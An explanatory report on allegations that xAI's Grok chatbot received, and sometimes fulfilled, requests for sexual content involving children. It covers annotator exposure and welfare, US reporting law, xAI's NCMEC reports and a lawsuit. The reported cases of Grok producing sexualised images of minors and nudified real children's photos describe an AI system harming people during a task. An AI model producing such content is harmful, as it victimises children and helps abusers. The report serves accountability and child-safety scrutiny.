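# Grok's annotators and requests for child sexual abuse material: the September 2025 Business Insider report and what followed

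## What Business Insider reported in September 2025

On 21 September, Business Insider (2025) reported that some workers who train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on the job. CSAM means sexual images or videos of children, which are illegal to make, hold or share. It counts as AI-generated if someone made or altered it with generative AI, whether or not they used a real child's photo. According to other outlets' accounts of the article, it also reported that users had asked Grok for sexual content about children and that Grok had sometimes supplied it.

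The details below come from a short summary of the article on Stanford University's cyberlaw website and from versions that other news outlets published over the following weeks. These accounts agree on the outline but differ on who saw what. The differences in wording matter because a request for illegal material is very different from the material itself.

### Grok and the people who train it

xAI released Grok in November 2023, eight months after Musk founded the company. People can use Grok through its own website and apps, the social network X and Tesla cars. xAI combined with X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. The company was still called xAI throughout the events of 2025. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October 2026, Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after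 President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

An annotator is a worker who labels, transcribes or rates material so that a model can learn from it. xAI calls its annotators "AI tutors". In September 2025 they were the company's largest team, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), and they sorted raw data into categories and added the context that a model lacks.

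Some of that raw data is what users say to Grok. When someone talks to the chatbot aloud, a tutor may later play the recording and transcribe it, and the paired audio and text help the model to recognise speech. Other tutors label Grok's output, and those labels shape later versions of the model. One worker told Business Insider that users "clearly didn't understand that there's people on the other end", according to Tangermann's article *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* on the technology site Futurism.

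*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, independently supports this part of the story. It drew on internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. One source, a manager, described a stream of sexual audio that reached the tutors in 2025, including lewd conversations between people in Teslas and the car's chatbot. xAI at first advised people on several teams to skip sexual content so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. Two people told the Post that this advice no longer held by the summer of 2025, and one person who worked on the image generator had heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine.

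### The sexual features

Over the same months, xAI was adding sexual features to Grok. In February 2025 it added a voice mode with a choice of personalities. TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* described an "unhinged" personality, which screamed at a user and insulted him, and a "sexy" one labeled 18+. The Decoder compared the "sexy" personality to a phone sex operator.

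In July, xAI added companions to Grok, which are animated characters with persistent personalities. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* reported that xAI offered the first two, Ani and Rudy, to paying subscribers. Rudy is a rude red panda, and Ani is a flirtatious anime-style woman who could undress on command. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained xAI's instructions for Ani, which called for jealousy, possessiveness and a constant readiness for sexual talk. By September, Grok also had an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting.

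Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy* noted that rival chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta usually blocked sexual requests. Experts told Business Insider that xAI's looser approach could make illegal content harder to weed out. Two former employees later told the technology publication The Information that pornographic and other adult activity made up more than half of Grok's traffic, Herald Business reported. That figure covers all adult content, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic concerned children.

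### Project Rabbit

Many of the explicit conversations reached tutors through Project Rabbit, a programme xAI set up to improve Grok's spoken conversation. Tutors transcribed users' exchanges with the chatbot, and one called the result "audio porn". *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025), from the Indian advertising and media trade publication Storyboard18, gives the fullest description of how xAI organised the work. The project had two branches, "Rabbit" for adult themes and "Fluffy" for teaching Grok to converse with children.

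Fluffy, the second branch, concerned children as users of the chatbot, and none of the accounts describes it as the place where tutors encountered sexual material about children. Grok has a voice mode for kids, with a story time and a trivia game, which Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* lists alongside the romantic, sexy and unhinged modes. Fluffy may have been preparation for a mode like this, though that is a guess based on its description.

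The dates come from a later article, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* (2025), published on 14 October. According to the article, the project began as ordinary voice work and quickly shifted towards sexual prompts from users. xAI paused it in the spring of 2025, resumed it after the "sexy" and "unhinged" modes came out, and ended it in August. This order is a little odd because both modes were already available in February. The restart may have followed a wider release, or the article may have compressed the order of events. Either way, the restart has no firm date. The article also links the project to the training of avatars such as Ani, who was available to the public only during the project's last few weeks.

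### Three claims that the coverage blurs

Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, and 12 of them described sexually explicit material. Retellings differ slightly on both numbers. Storyboard18's October account gives 30 interviews rather than more than 30, and its earlier *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025) gives "more than a dozen" witnesses in one paragraph and "at least 12" in another.

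The accounts disagree more seriously about what the 12 workers had seen. Tangermann wrote that all 12 regularly encountered explicit material, including AI-generated CSAM. Republic World wrote that the 12 had dealt with explicit material, including *requests* to generate CSAM. The Stanford summary attributes sightings of AI-generated CSAM only to "some" workers. The safest reading is that 12 people described explicit material and an unstated number of them described material about children. Quoting the figure as "12 workers saw CSAM" would be a mistake.

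The best-supported claim is that users asked for sexual content about children. Storyboard18 reported on 24 September, separately from the other claims, that some users wanted sexual images of children and some wanted written stories. Two other retellings match this. Tutors need no special knowledge to recognise a request, because they read or hear it themselves, and a user can make one whatever Grok does in response. xAI also instructed workers to flag CSAM and other illegal content in an internal system, which quarantined it so that it would not influence later training. More recently, workers also had to report such cases to their managers. A company has little reason to write rules like these unless it expects the material to turn up.

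According to the Stanford summary, Business Insider reported that tutors saw AI-generated CSAM itself as well as requests for it. Tangermann mentions images, videos and audio files "related to CSAM", a phrase that may cover more than the strict term, which doesn't usually include audio. Neither account makes clear where the files came from. Since March 2025 users had been able to upload a picture to Grok and ask for changes to it, so a tutor who opened such a conversation could have been looking at something the user had made with another company's tool.

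The claim that Grok itself generated CSAM has the least support in the accounts. Storyboard18 reported on 24 September that staff said Grok had done so "in certain instances", while its article from the day before said "on rare occasions". Both versions come from this one outlet, which was retelling another outlet's interviews. The claim is still serious, because a tutor who sees a request next to Grok's reply can know first-hand what the chatbot did, and several people with that access would be good witnesses.

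The earlier article refers to explicit stories and images involving minors, and then to Grok generating "such material", which could mean either. If Grok produced an image, that was CSAM as defined above. If it wrote sexual text about a child, that was a grave failure of its safeguards, but not CSAM, because the text was not an image or a video. The retellings leave both possibilities open, and they do not mention which version of Grok was involved or whether the user ever received the result.

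The testimony also doesn't establish how often any of this happened, and "rare" is not quantified. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many conversations tutors reviewed and roughly how xAI picked them. Even a handful of cases in a random sample of all conversations would imply many more that nobody reviewed, but the same handful would imply far fewer if xAI sent tutors mostly difficult or explicit conversations. Several witnesses may also have been describing the same files. The figure of 12 out of 30 doesn't give a rate either, because reporters look for people who have something to tell, and a tutor who spent the year on mathematics problems would have had less reason to talk to them.

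Outside evidence supports only part of Business Insider's account. Siddiqui and colleagues at the Post confirmed that explicit user audio reached the tutors and obtained a copy of the waiver in which xAI warned staff about disturbing content. This makes Business Insider's witnesses more credible in general, since people who were right about the audio and the agreements probably did not invent the rest. But the Post's sources did not describe tutors finding CSAM in their work queues, or Grok producing it for users during the months of Project Rabbit. The anonymous interviews remain the main evidence for those two claims.

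### xAI's response and the layoffs

xAI had issued no official response to the allegations by the middle of October, according to Storyboard18. Several outlets set the testimony against Musk's repeated statement that removing child sexual exploitation material was his "priority #1". He had said this about X, the social network, and it does not answer anything the tutors described. Tangermann also pointed out that xAI had filed no reports for 2024 with the US non-profit that collects them from technology companies.

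The article appeared nine days after a large cut to the workforce it described. On the night of Friday 12 September, xAI emailed its annotators that it was shrinking its team of generalist tutors. At least 500 people lost their jobs, Reuters reported, citing an earlier Business Insider story. They would receive pay until their contracts ended or until 30 November, but they lost access to the company's systems the same day. xAI did reply to a request for comment on the layoffs, pointing to a post on X in which it said it was hiring across several fields and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors by "10X".

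None of the accounts links the layoffs to what the tutors had seen, and the timing alone is weak evidence. The layoffs do make the testimony somewhat harder to assess, because some of the former workers Business Insider interviewed may have just lost their jobs, which could have given them a grievance and less to fear from talking to a reporter. It is unknown how many were in that position. According to Tangermann, those who left included senior employees and the people in charge of data annotation, around the time xAI's rules began requiring tutors to report CSAM to their managers.

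## What reviewing this material asked of xAI's workers

A tutor who comes across CSAM briefly does a content moderator's job, and technology companies have had written guidance on that job for over a decade. In 2013 the Technology Coalition, a group of internet companies that then included Facebook, Google and Microsoft, produced the *Employee Resilience Guidebook for Handling Child Sexual Abuse Images*. It offered sample practices rather than requirements, and it was written for staff who investigate illegal images, so it is an imperfect fit for people who train a chatbot. More recent advice for annotators is similar. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of language technology, suggests limiting daily exposure, giving workers clear ways to opt out, providing mental health resources and sharing difficult tasks across a team.

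Before hiring, a well-run company tells candidates what they may see and gives them a real chance to refuse. Once they start work, it limits how much of this material they see and gives them a clear rule for suspected CSAM, which is to stop, flag it and isolate it without copying it. It provides counselling during the work and afterwards. Much more is known about how xAI handled consent than about how it handled the later steps.

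### The risk to reviewers

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and separately followed 45 technology workers in the United States. The American group included moderators, as well as data labellers and support staff who didn't expect to handle much graphic content. In both samples, about a quarter of the moderators scored above the questionnaire cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and more than 40% scored above the one for depression. The researchers also gave the American group clinical interviews. In that group, the moderators' PTSD symptoms were far more severe than the other workers', by 1.5 standard deviations, and the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. These differences are rough because the group had only 45 people.

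The comparison is useful because xAI's tutors were also data labellers. It suggests that the danger comes from the content and working conditions rather than from labelling itself. A labeller who starts receiving a stream of disturbing material is in a situation closer to a moderator's. How close xAI's tutors came to that situation is unknown, because no account gives the amount each of them saw.

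How often moderators see distressing content seems to matter. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, about a third of whom had encountered CSAM. Those who saw distressing content every day scored more than four points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored about the same as people who saw it less often. A survey taken at one moment can't prove that daily exposure caused the distress, but the pattern is a reason to keep anyone from doing this work every day. The employer's attitude seems to matter too, since Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellness.

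Most of this research concerns images, but tutors on Project Rabbit worked largely with audio. *A behavioral health needs assessment and general psychological well‐being*, a study of digital forensic examiners, found more fatigue, hypersensitivity and loss of pleasure among those who analysed audio than among those who didn't. Image analysts did worse on a longer list of symptoms, so listening to this material may be less harmful than looking at it.

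xAI also asked tutors to read semi-pornographic scripts, according to Storyboard18. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that taking part in disturbing material can cause guilt and shame of a kind that watching it may not. Their subject is red-teamers, who play malicious users to test a model's safeguards, so the parallel with reading an adult script is loose.

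Ryan (2026), in *Trauma behind the algorithm*, points out that researchers know less about annotators than about moderators. Ryan draws on workers' published testimony to argue that part of the trauma comes from not knowing whether the violence on the screen is real. AI-generated CSAM would make this worse, because a tutor might be unable to tell whether an image shows a real child who needs help.

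### The waiver and the hiring question

The Technology Coalition recommends naming the crime plainly in the first interview and letting candidates talk to people who already do the work. After hiring, it says, new reviewers should have a controlled first exposure to the material alongside experienced colleagues or a counsellor. It also recommends using volunteers wherever possible.

xAI's approach was cruder. In the spring of 2025, a few weeks before Musk left his government post, the company sent its human data team a waiver asking them to pledge to work with profane content, including sexual material. Siddiqui and colleagues quote its warning that such content "may be disturbing, traumatising, and/or cause you psychological stress". That is a frank description of the risk, but nothing in the passages they quote mentions children or illegal material. Someone could sign it expecting ordinary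 pornography.

Soon after Musk returned to xAI, human resources told the team in a note to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material. Asking at that stage was better timing, since candidates can still turn down the job. Storyboard18 reported that xAI later looked for recruits with experience of adult content. But comfort with pornography is a poor predictor of how someone will react to the sexual abuse of a child, and candidates asked only about "explicit material" would not learn from the question that child sexual abuse might come up.

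A waiver signed by an existing employee can count as consent if the employee is able to refuse and keep comparable work. xAI had other work to offer, so transfers were at least possible, but neither the Post's investigation nor the retellings of Business Insider's article explain what happened to anyone who declined. Without a transfer, employees had to sign or risk losing a job they had accepted on different terms. Some of the team found the waiver alarming, though that doesn't show that xAI threatened anybody.

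In xAI's defence, jobs change, and a warning is better than silence. Even the Coalition accepts that a company may have to place people in these roles, but it expects the company to prepare and support them. Signing a waiver does nothing to reduce the harm. Pendse and colleagues argue that the employer remains responsible for identifying hazards and protecting staff from them. They note that OpenAI's own account of its external red-teaming lists mental health resources and fair pay alongside informed consent. On the available evidence, xAI's waiver did little more than notify workers that their job had changed.

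A pending lawsuit may reveal more about how safe it was to object at xAI. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported that Devin Kim, an AI engineer, alleges the company fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok. Kim was not a tutor and his complaints were about the model's safety, so even if he wins, the case will be only indirect evidence of whether annotators could safely turn down a task.

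### From skipping sexual material to labelling it

xAI's early advice to skip sexual content gave tutors a simple way to limit their own exposure. They could move on as soon as they recognised what they were looking at.

Skipping explicit material also kept xAI's own staff from teaching Grok to produce sexual content. Training on explicit transcripts makes a model better at following that kind of conversation, and if a tutor marks an explicit reply as good, training makes similar replies more likely. Skipping was only a partial safeguard, because a model also learns from the internet text and images in its original training data.

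By the summer of 2025, the advice had changed. One employee told Siddiqui and colleagues that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

Labeling such material can be justified, depending on what the labels are for. As Ryan explains, annotators also label abusive content so that a model can learn to detect and filter it, and a company that skips all of it has fewer examples for building a filter. But according to the Post, tutors encountered the explicit audio while training Grok to engage in sexual conversations, which is close to the opposite of filtering them.

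User demand for sexual material would have made the old rule difficult to keep. In June 2026, The Information reported the two employees' estimate that adult content made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic (quoted in Gruber, 2026). If the share was similar a year earlier, a team that skipped sexual material would have discarded much of what users sent.

No account suggests that xAI extended the change to CSAM, which tutors still had to flag. But a tutor can't flag a recording without hearing some of it. Tutors who no longer skipped sexual material would open more of it and spend longer on it, so they were more likely to come across a child in it.

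### Flagging, limits and counselling

A tutor who saves a suspicious file, or sends it to a colleague for a second opinion, may be committing an offence, and sending it also exposes the colleague to the material. The Technology Coalition therefore recommends secure servers that only the investigating team can access, and named staff with specific training. xAI's internal flagging system met the basic need to isolate the material and keep it out of model training. xAI later required tutors to tell their managers too, which was sensible because a flag can trigger a legal duty to report and managers have more authority.

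Staff had to review hundreds of explicit images, videos and audio files, according to Storyboard18, but that number is hard to judge without a time period. The accounts leave out who could open quarantined files, whether those people had any training, whether a tutor could stop partway through an item without a penalty, and whether there was a daily limit on exposure.

Published advice differs on whether to concentrate the work among a few people. The Coalition notes that many companies centralise it to limit how many people see the material and make the setting easier to control. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* warns against leaving difficult tasks to a few individuals. Spence and DeMarco's result favours rotation, at least for anyone who would otherwise see such content every day. A dedicated programme like Project Rabbit could have worked under either approach only if xAI gave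 its tutors regular breaks or extra support, and no account describes either.

The Coalition recommends counselling from an outside professional, so that staff can speak in confidence, and suggests making some sessions mandatory to remove the stigma. For a large company, it gives the example of a group session every month and an individual one every quarter. Counselling has a mixed record. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from witnessing other people's suffering), but their general distress was not significantly lower. Moderators who worried about confidentiality had worse mental health on every measure.

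The most encouraging result comes from *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), which tracked 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who had access to resilience training during paid hours. Their secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly over the study, although burnout and resilience got slightly worse. But the researchers work for TaskUs and had no comparison group, and only 131 moderators remained in the data at the last stage. Those who coped badly may have been the ones who left.

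xAI may have offered counselling to its tutors, but neither the Post nor the retellings of Business Insider's article mention any. Nor do they mention support for people who had left. That gap is important because, as Spence and DeMarco point out, symptoms of secondary trauma may not appear immediately. Some of the annotators laid off in September 2025 could have become ill after their last contact with the company.

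### What workers said, and who objected

The testimony is consistent with the research, though it can't show how common the harm was. Tangermann reported that one former worker, who had quit over the amount of upsetting material, told Business Insider the job took "thick skin" and still felt bad. Another was shocked by how many people were looking for such content and said, "It actually made me sick." Storyboard18 wrote that some staff said they left because of psychological strain.

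Engineers objected as well as tutors. The Information also reported that engineers were disturbed to see Grok generating pornography of real people without their consent, according to *Over half of traffic to Musk's AI Grok is adult content* (Lee, 2026). Some left after xAI assigned them to work on the companion Ani instead of technical projects. A former employee told The Verge that many colleagues had become disillusioned with the focus on adult content, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

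Even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests for pornographic or nude imagery, apparently because it was cheaper to use. This suggests that asking only some job candidates about explicit material would miss others who could encounter it, such as programmers reviewing requests to a coding model, who have little reason to expect pornography.

### Listening to people who think they are alone

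Some tutors were uncomfortable because they felt they were "eavesdropping" on users, a concern unrelated to CSAM. One told Business Insider that people asked for things the worker wouldn't even feel comfortable typing into Google. The recordings from Teslas could also include passengers who had never signed up for Grok. Even if the terms of service disclose human review, users may not have noticed. It is unclear from the workers' accounts what xAI told users, or whether it removed identifying details before tutors listened.

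Still, a company that had nobody review this material would miss a good deal of it. The usual automated check for CSAM compares a file with a database of known illegal images. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that an image newly edited with AI won't automatically match anything in the database. The check can't catch spoken or written requests either, because they aren't images. A person can often recognise from the context that a conversation concerns a child.

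The philosopher Juan Espíndola, whose work Ryan discusses, argues that AI should replace humans in moderating CSAM. Better software should reduce the amount that people have to see. But Spence and DeMarco note that moderators still have to check what automated filters flag, and *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a related trend in annotation, where people get more of the sensitive tasks as companies automate the routine ones.

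Human review is easiest to justify when a small, trained team sees only what software or a user has flagged, because most users would not have their conversations read and most tutors would not have to see the material. It is much harder to justify for Project Rabbit, where tutors were transcribing private conversations to improve a product.

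## Reporting to the authorities: the law and xAI's record

When one of xAI's tutors flags suspected CSAM, the company may have a legal duty under section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code to report it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, receives reports through its CyberTipline and passes cases to police. xAI filed more than 135,000 reports for 2025, but police could at first do little with most of them.

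### What the law requires

The duty applies to a "provider", which broadly means a company that offers communication, storage or computing services to the public. Congress devised those categories in the 1980s, so how they apply to a chatbot is debatable. xAI hasn't argued that it falls outside them. Wifredo Fernández (2026), its head of government affairs for the Americas, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company was committed to its obligations under the section.

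The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, requires a provider to report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation. The provider needn't be certain that a crime took place, but a general suspicion that its service contains CSAM isn't enough. The listed offences include making, sharing and possessing child pornography (the statute's term for CSAM), sex trafficking of a minor, and enticing a minor into sexual activity. If the facts suggest only that someone may be planning a child pornography offence, reporting is optional.

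In May 2024, the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, or REPORT Act, added trafficking and enticement to the list of offenses companies must report. It also raised the maximum fine for a first "knowing and willful" failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. For later failures, the maximum rose from $300,000 to $1 million for the larger providers and $850,000 for the smaller ones. Companies must now preserve the contents of a report for one year instead of 90 days.

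The law doesn't require a provider to monitor its users or scan for illegal content, so a company that looks less usually has less to report. In *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?*, the law firm Traverse Legal warns AI companies that the more they inspect, the more they need a documented reporting process.

The law also leaves the contents of a report to the provider's "sole discretion", so the provider may omit the user's email address, the IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection) and even the image.

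### How the law applies to Grok

If Grok refuses a user's request for a sexual image of a child, no image exists, but the main child pornography offences also cover attempts, and a serious request might count as one. xAI would then have to report it. On a narrower reading, the request only suggests that an offence may be planned, so reporting is voluntary. Often no person will have seen the request, and the statute doesn't specify whether an automated refusal gives a company "actual knowledge". Some companies report such requests anyway. NCMEC's policy paper *Briefly* lists text prompts intended to produce CSAM among the things NCMEC receives.

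A written story normally creates no duty to report, because text isn't CSAM. An obscene story can break other federal laws, but section 2258A doesn't list them. A duty can arise if the conversation reveals a crime against a real child. For example, a user who describes how he is grooming a child may be committing enticement, which companies have had to report since the REPORT Act.

If a user uploads a real child's photo with a sexual request, xAI's duty to report depends on the photo and on what Grok does. If the photo is already CSAM, xAI must report it as soon as it knows. An ordinary family photo is legal, but the federal definition of CSAM includes pictures altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct. If Grok makes such a picture and xAI knows about it, xAI must report it. It is less certain whether a sexualised edit that stops short of nudity meets the definition.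 If Grok refuses, the question is again whether xAI must report an attempt, though the case for a duty is stronger because the user has picked out a real child.

The case for a duty to report is strongest when an annotator has seen a generated image, at least if the image looks real. The statute doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, but the law generally treats an employer as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. xAI would also struggle to deny knowledge of a file in its own quarantine system. An image made by a model isn't exempt, because the definition covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child.

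The current ban on computer-generated images is more open to constitutional challenge when no real child was involved. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an earlier, broader ban, and it is unsettled how far the current one can reach. Drawings and cartoons of invented children mostly fall under a separate obscenity law, which isn't on the list of offenses companies must report. A company doesn't have to resolve these questions before reporting, because an apparent violation is enough.

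### From no reports to more than a thousand a day

xAI's lack of reports for 2024, which Tangermann took from NCMEC's figures, doesn't prove a violation, because the company had no duty to search and may not have known of anything it had to report. It also doesn't mean that Musk's companies reported nothing. X Corp., which ran the social network and was then separate from xAI, filed 686,176 reports in 2024. Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) wrote to the company to ask why this was 21% lower than the 870,503 it had filed in 2023. Some of X's reports could have concerned Grok, which people could use through the network, but her letter gives no breakdown.

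According to Fernández, xAI filed over 135,000 reports in 2025, or about 370 a day. By 22 April 2026, it had filed over 127,000 more, or about 1,130 a day.

NCMEC cautions in *Data Insights* that its counts measure the level of reporting, not how common a crime is, so a threefold rise in reports doesn't mean that abuse tripled. A company may report more because it has more users, detects more or sets a lower threshold for reporting. When OpenAI's reports rose in 2025, a spokesperson pointed to extra review capacity, new ways to upload images and the growing popularity of its products, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025).

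xAI's daily average for 2025 may also understate its rate by the end of the year. If the company started filing partway through 2025, which is plausible after a year with no reports, its rate by December would have been well above 370 a day. By 10 January 2026, xAI had also resubmitted, with more complete information, reports on 28,255 users. If the 2026 total includes one resubmitted report for each of these users, the rate of new reports was closer to 880 a day.

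Some of the increase was probably real. From late 2025 into early 2026, people used xAI's tools to make many altered photos of women and children in bikinis or less, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

For a rough comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025. xAI was therefore reporting at a higher rate in early 2026, although ChatGPT is much more widely used than Grok. Grok may have attracted more abuse, or the two companies may divide the same conduct into reports differently. OpenAI says that it may file several reports on one user or one piece of content, and that its total includes supplemental reports. It also publishes the number of items it reported, 126,226 in the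 first half of 2026, but Fernández gave no such number for xAI.

### Reports that police could not use

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation, Presses Tech* (2026), more than 90% of xAI's reports for 2025, or over 120,000, were originally not actionable. They lacked enough information about the user or location for police to pursue them.

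NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names xAI among 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. Without a location, NCMEC can make a report available to federal agencies but can't refer it to the local police. Among other companies, the dating app Grindr gave location information in only 4% of its 111,000 reports, and Amazon's AI division gave none in 1.1 million. The law leaves the contents of a report to the company's discretion, so a nearly empty report can still comply.

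NCMEC and xAI agree that they met about the problem and that xAI then resubmitted its reports, but they disagree about how willingly xAI did so. According to the committee's summary of NCMEC's account, NCMEC met xAI staff at the company's headquarters in 2025 and "ultimately was forced to escalate the situation to X Corp.", and xAI resubmitted all its past reports only after X Corp. intervened. Fernández wrote that xAI received the feedback in late 2025 and "promptly arranged a live meeting", but he didn't mention X Corp.

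Both accounts could be partly right, since xAI may have moved quickly once X Corp. got involved. NCMEC is the more credible source on the escalation, because it relies on companies' cooperation and had little to gain from inventing a dispute, while xAI was defending itself to a Senate committee. xAI and X Corp. had already combined, so NCMEC was in effect going over the heads of the staff it had been dealing with.

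The committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), wrote to Musk on 8 April 2026 as part of an inquiry into eight companies. He asked what xAI had changed in response to NCMEC's feedback and what it had done about location information. He also noted NCMEC's view that the company had already improved. Fernández replied two weeks later that every report in 2026 contained expanded data, with names, email addresses and phone numbers where available, and that xAI had also added IP addresses and session data.

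In August, NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting and that police were receiving more actionable reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists xAI's resubmission among the changes that followed his oversight, but the dates don't support this. xAI says it had resubmitted by 10 January, and Grassley didn't write to NCMEC until 2 March. The committee's announcement in April also described the resubmission as already done.

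The inquiry may have led to later improvements. By August xAI was also including dates of birth, screen names and, where relevant, the prompt behind a generated image, none of which Fernández had mentioned in April. A prompt could help investigators establish what a user intended. But the committee gave no new figure for the share of xAI's reports that are actionable, and it said only that "the majority of reports" included location information.

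### The 440,000 figure and the "Generative AI" checkbox

Covering the Business Insider article, Tangermann wrote that NCMEC had received over 440,000 reports "of AI CSAM" in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 6,000 a year earlier. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gives the numbers as 440,419 and 6,835. They cover all reports of generative AI related to child sexual exploitation, a much broader category than AI-generated CSAM. The "fewer than 6,000" may be a slip, since the same table lists 5,976 reports of child sex trafficking.

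Much of the total came from Amazon. In January 2026, after a Bloomberg investigation, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had filed about 380,000 AI-related reports in those six months. The reports came from automated scans that compared Amazon's AI training data with known abuse images. Amazon said that none of them concerned AI-generated material, and that it had deliberately set the scan to catch too much rather than too little.

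After human review, Amazon found that 99.6% of its roughly 1.1 million reports for 2025 were false positives and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire, Prompts Improved Reporting*. Amazon later retracted the false reports.

The misunderstanding was possible because the CyberTipline form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies could tick it for a new AI-generated image, a written request, an old abuse image that a user had uploaded with a prompt, or a match in training data. Unless the company added an explanation, the reports looked the same. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of building a more detailed system, but that reports could only be as good as the information companies chose to provide.

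Companies also fail to label much AI-generated material. They marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI* page. NCMEC itself has counted more than 158,000 images and videos of AI-generated CSAM since 2023.

In 2025, NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI. Excluding Amazon's, more than 182,000 involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. The committee's breakdown suggests that only about 7,000 of these concerned users who had generated or possessed it. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to create it with an uploaded file and a text prompt, and 145,000 concerned users who had engaged with or altered a CSAM file using AI, without a text prompt. A further 133,000 reports contained too little information to show how anyone had used AI. The committee didn't divide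 these figures by company, so they don't show how many of xAI's reports were about images that Grok had made.

### The case of Jane Doe 4

A lawsuit against xAI describes the harm an incomplete report can do. In July 2026 a Wyoming woman, called Jane Doe 4 in the complaint, joined a class action over sexual images made from real people's childhood photos. Her claims are allegations. The company didn't respond to requests for comment from NPR or from CyberScoop for *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* (2026), and NCMEC declined to discuss the case with NPR.

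She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to turn a photo of her at about 11 years old into roughly 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos. According to the complaint, xAI sent NCMEC only one tip about her case, in February 2026, after he asked for an image of extreme sexual violence. Lieff Cabraser (2026), the law firm representing her, says the tip contained the original photo but none of the generated images and no IP address. Investigators allegedly asked xAI for the missing information several times and got no answer, which delayed them for weeks. When they identified the stepfather, they found he had traded the images with other people online.

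If the allegations are accurate, the omissions together meant that investigators who opened the report would have found the original image, a legal family photo, and no quick way to locate the person who uploaded it. Any delay would also have given him more time to share the images.

The timing is awkward for xAI because the tip came after the January resubmission, in a year when, according to Fernández, every report contained the expanded data. He didn't say when xAI began including IP addresses, so it may have done so after sending this tip. Its alleged silence is harder to explain, though the company may have been waiting for a warrant or a subpoena, since Fernández wrote that it works with police "pursuant to appropriate legal process". It isn't clear from the published accounts of the complaint whether investigators had one. Section 2258A required xAI to preserve the material for a year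 but doesn't require a company to answer follow-up questions.

It is also unclear why there was only one tip for about 7,000 images. If xAI knew about the other images and chose not to report them, it may have broken the law. If it didn't know, it probably had no duty to report them, but its safeguards missed thousands of images of the same child.

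## Keeping such content out of Grok: rules, objections and later cases

Supporting reviewers and reporting to police both happen after someone has asked for abusive material. xAI also needs to stop Grok from producing it. The company had a written ban on sexualising children well before the tutors spoke to Business Insider, but it allowed other sexual content, and critics argue that this makes the ban much harder to enforce.

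### What xAI's rules allow

xAI's acceptable use policy sets rules for users. The version that took effect on 2 January 2025 banned "the sexualization or exploitation of children" and pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, but not adult content in general (xAI, 2025). The ban on sexualising children was still in place a year later, when Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that Grok had apparently broken it.

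The current policy, which SpaceXSI (2026) put into effect on 14 August 2026, keeps both bans. It also forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's image to place them in a sexual context. It still has no general ban on adult content.

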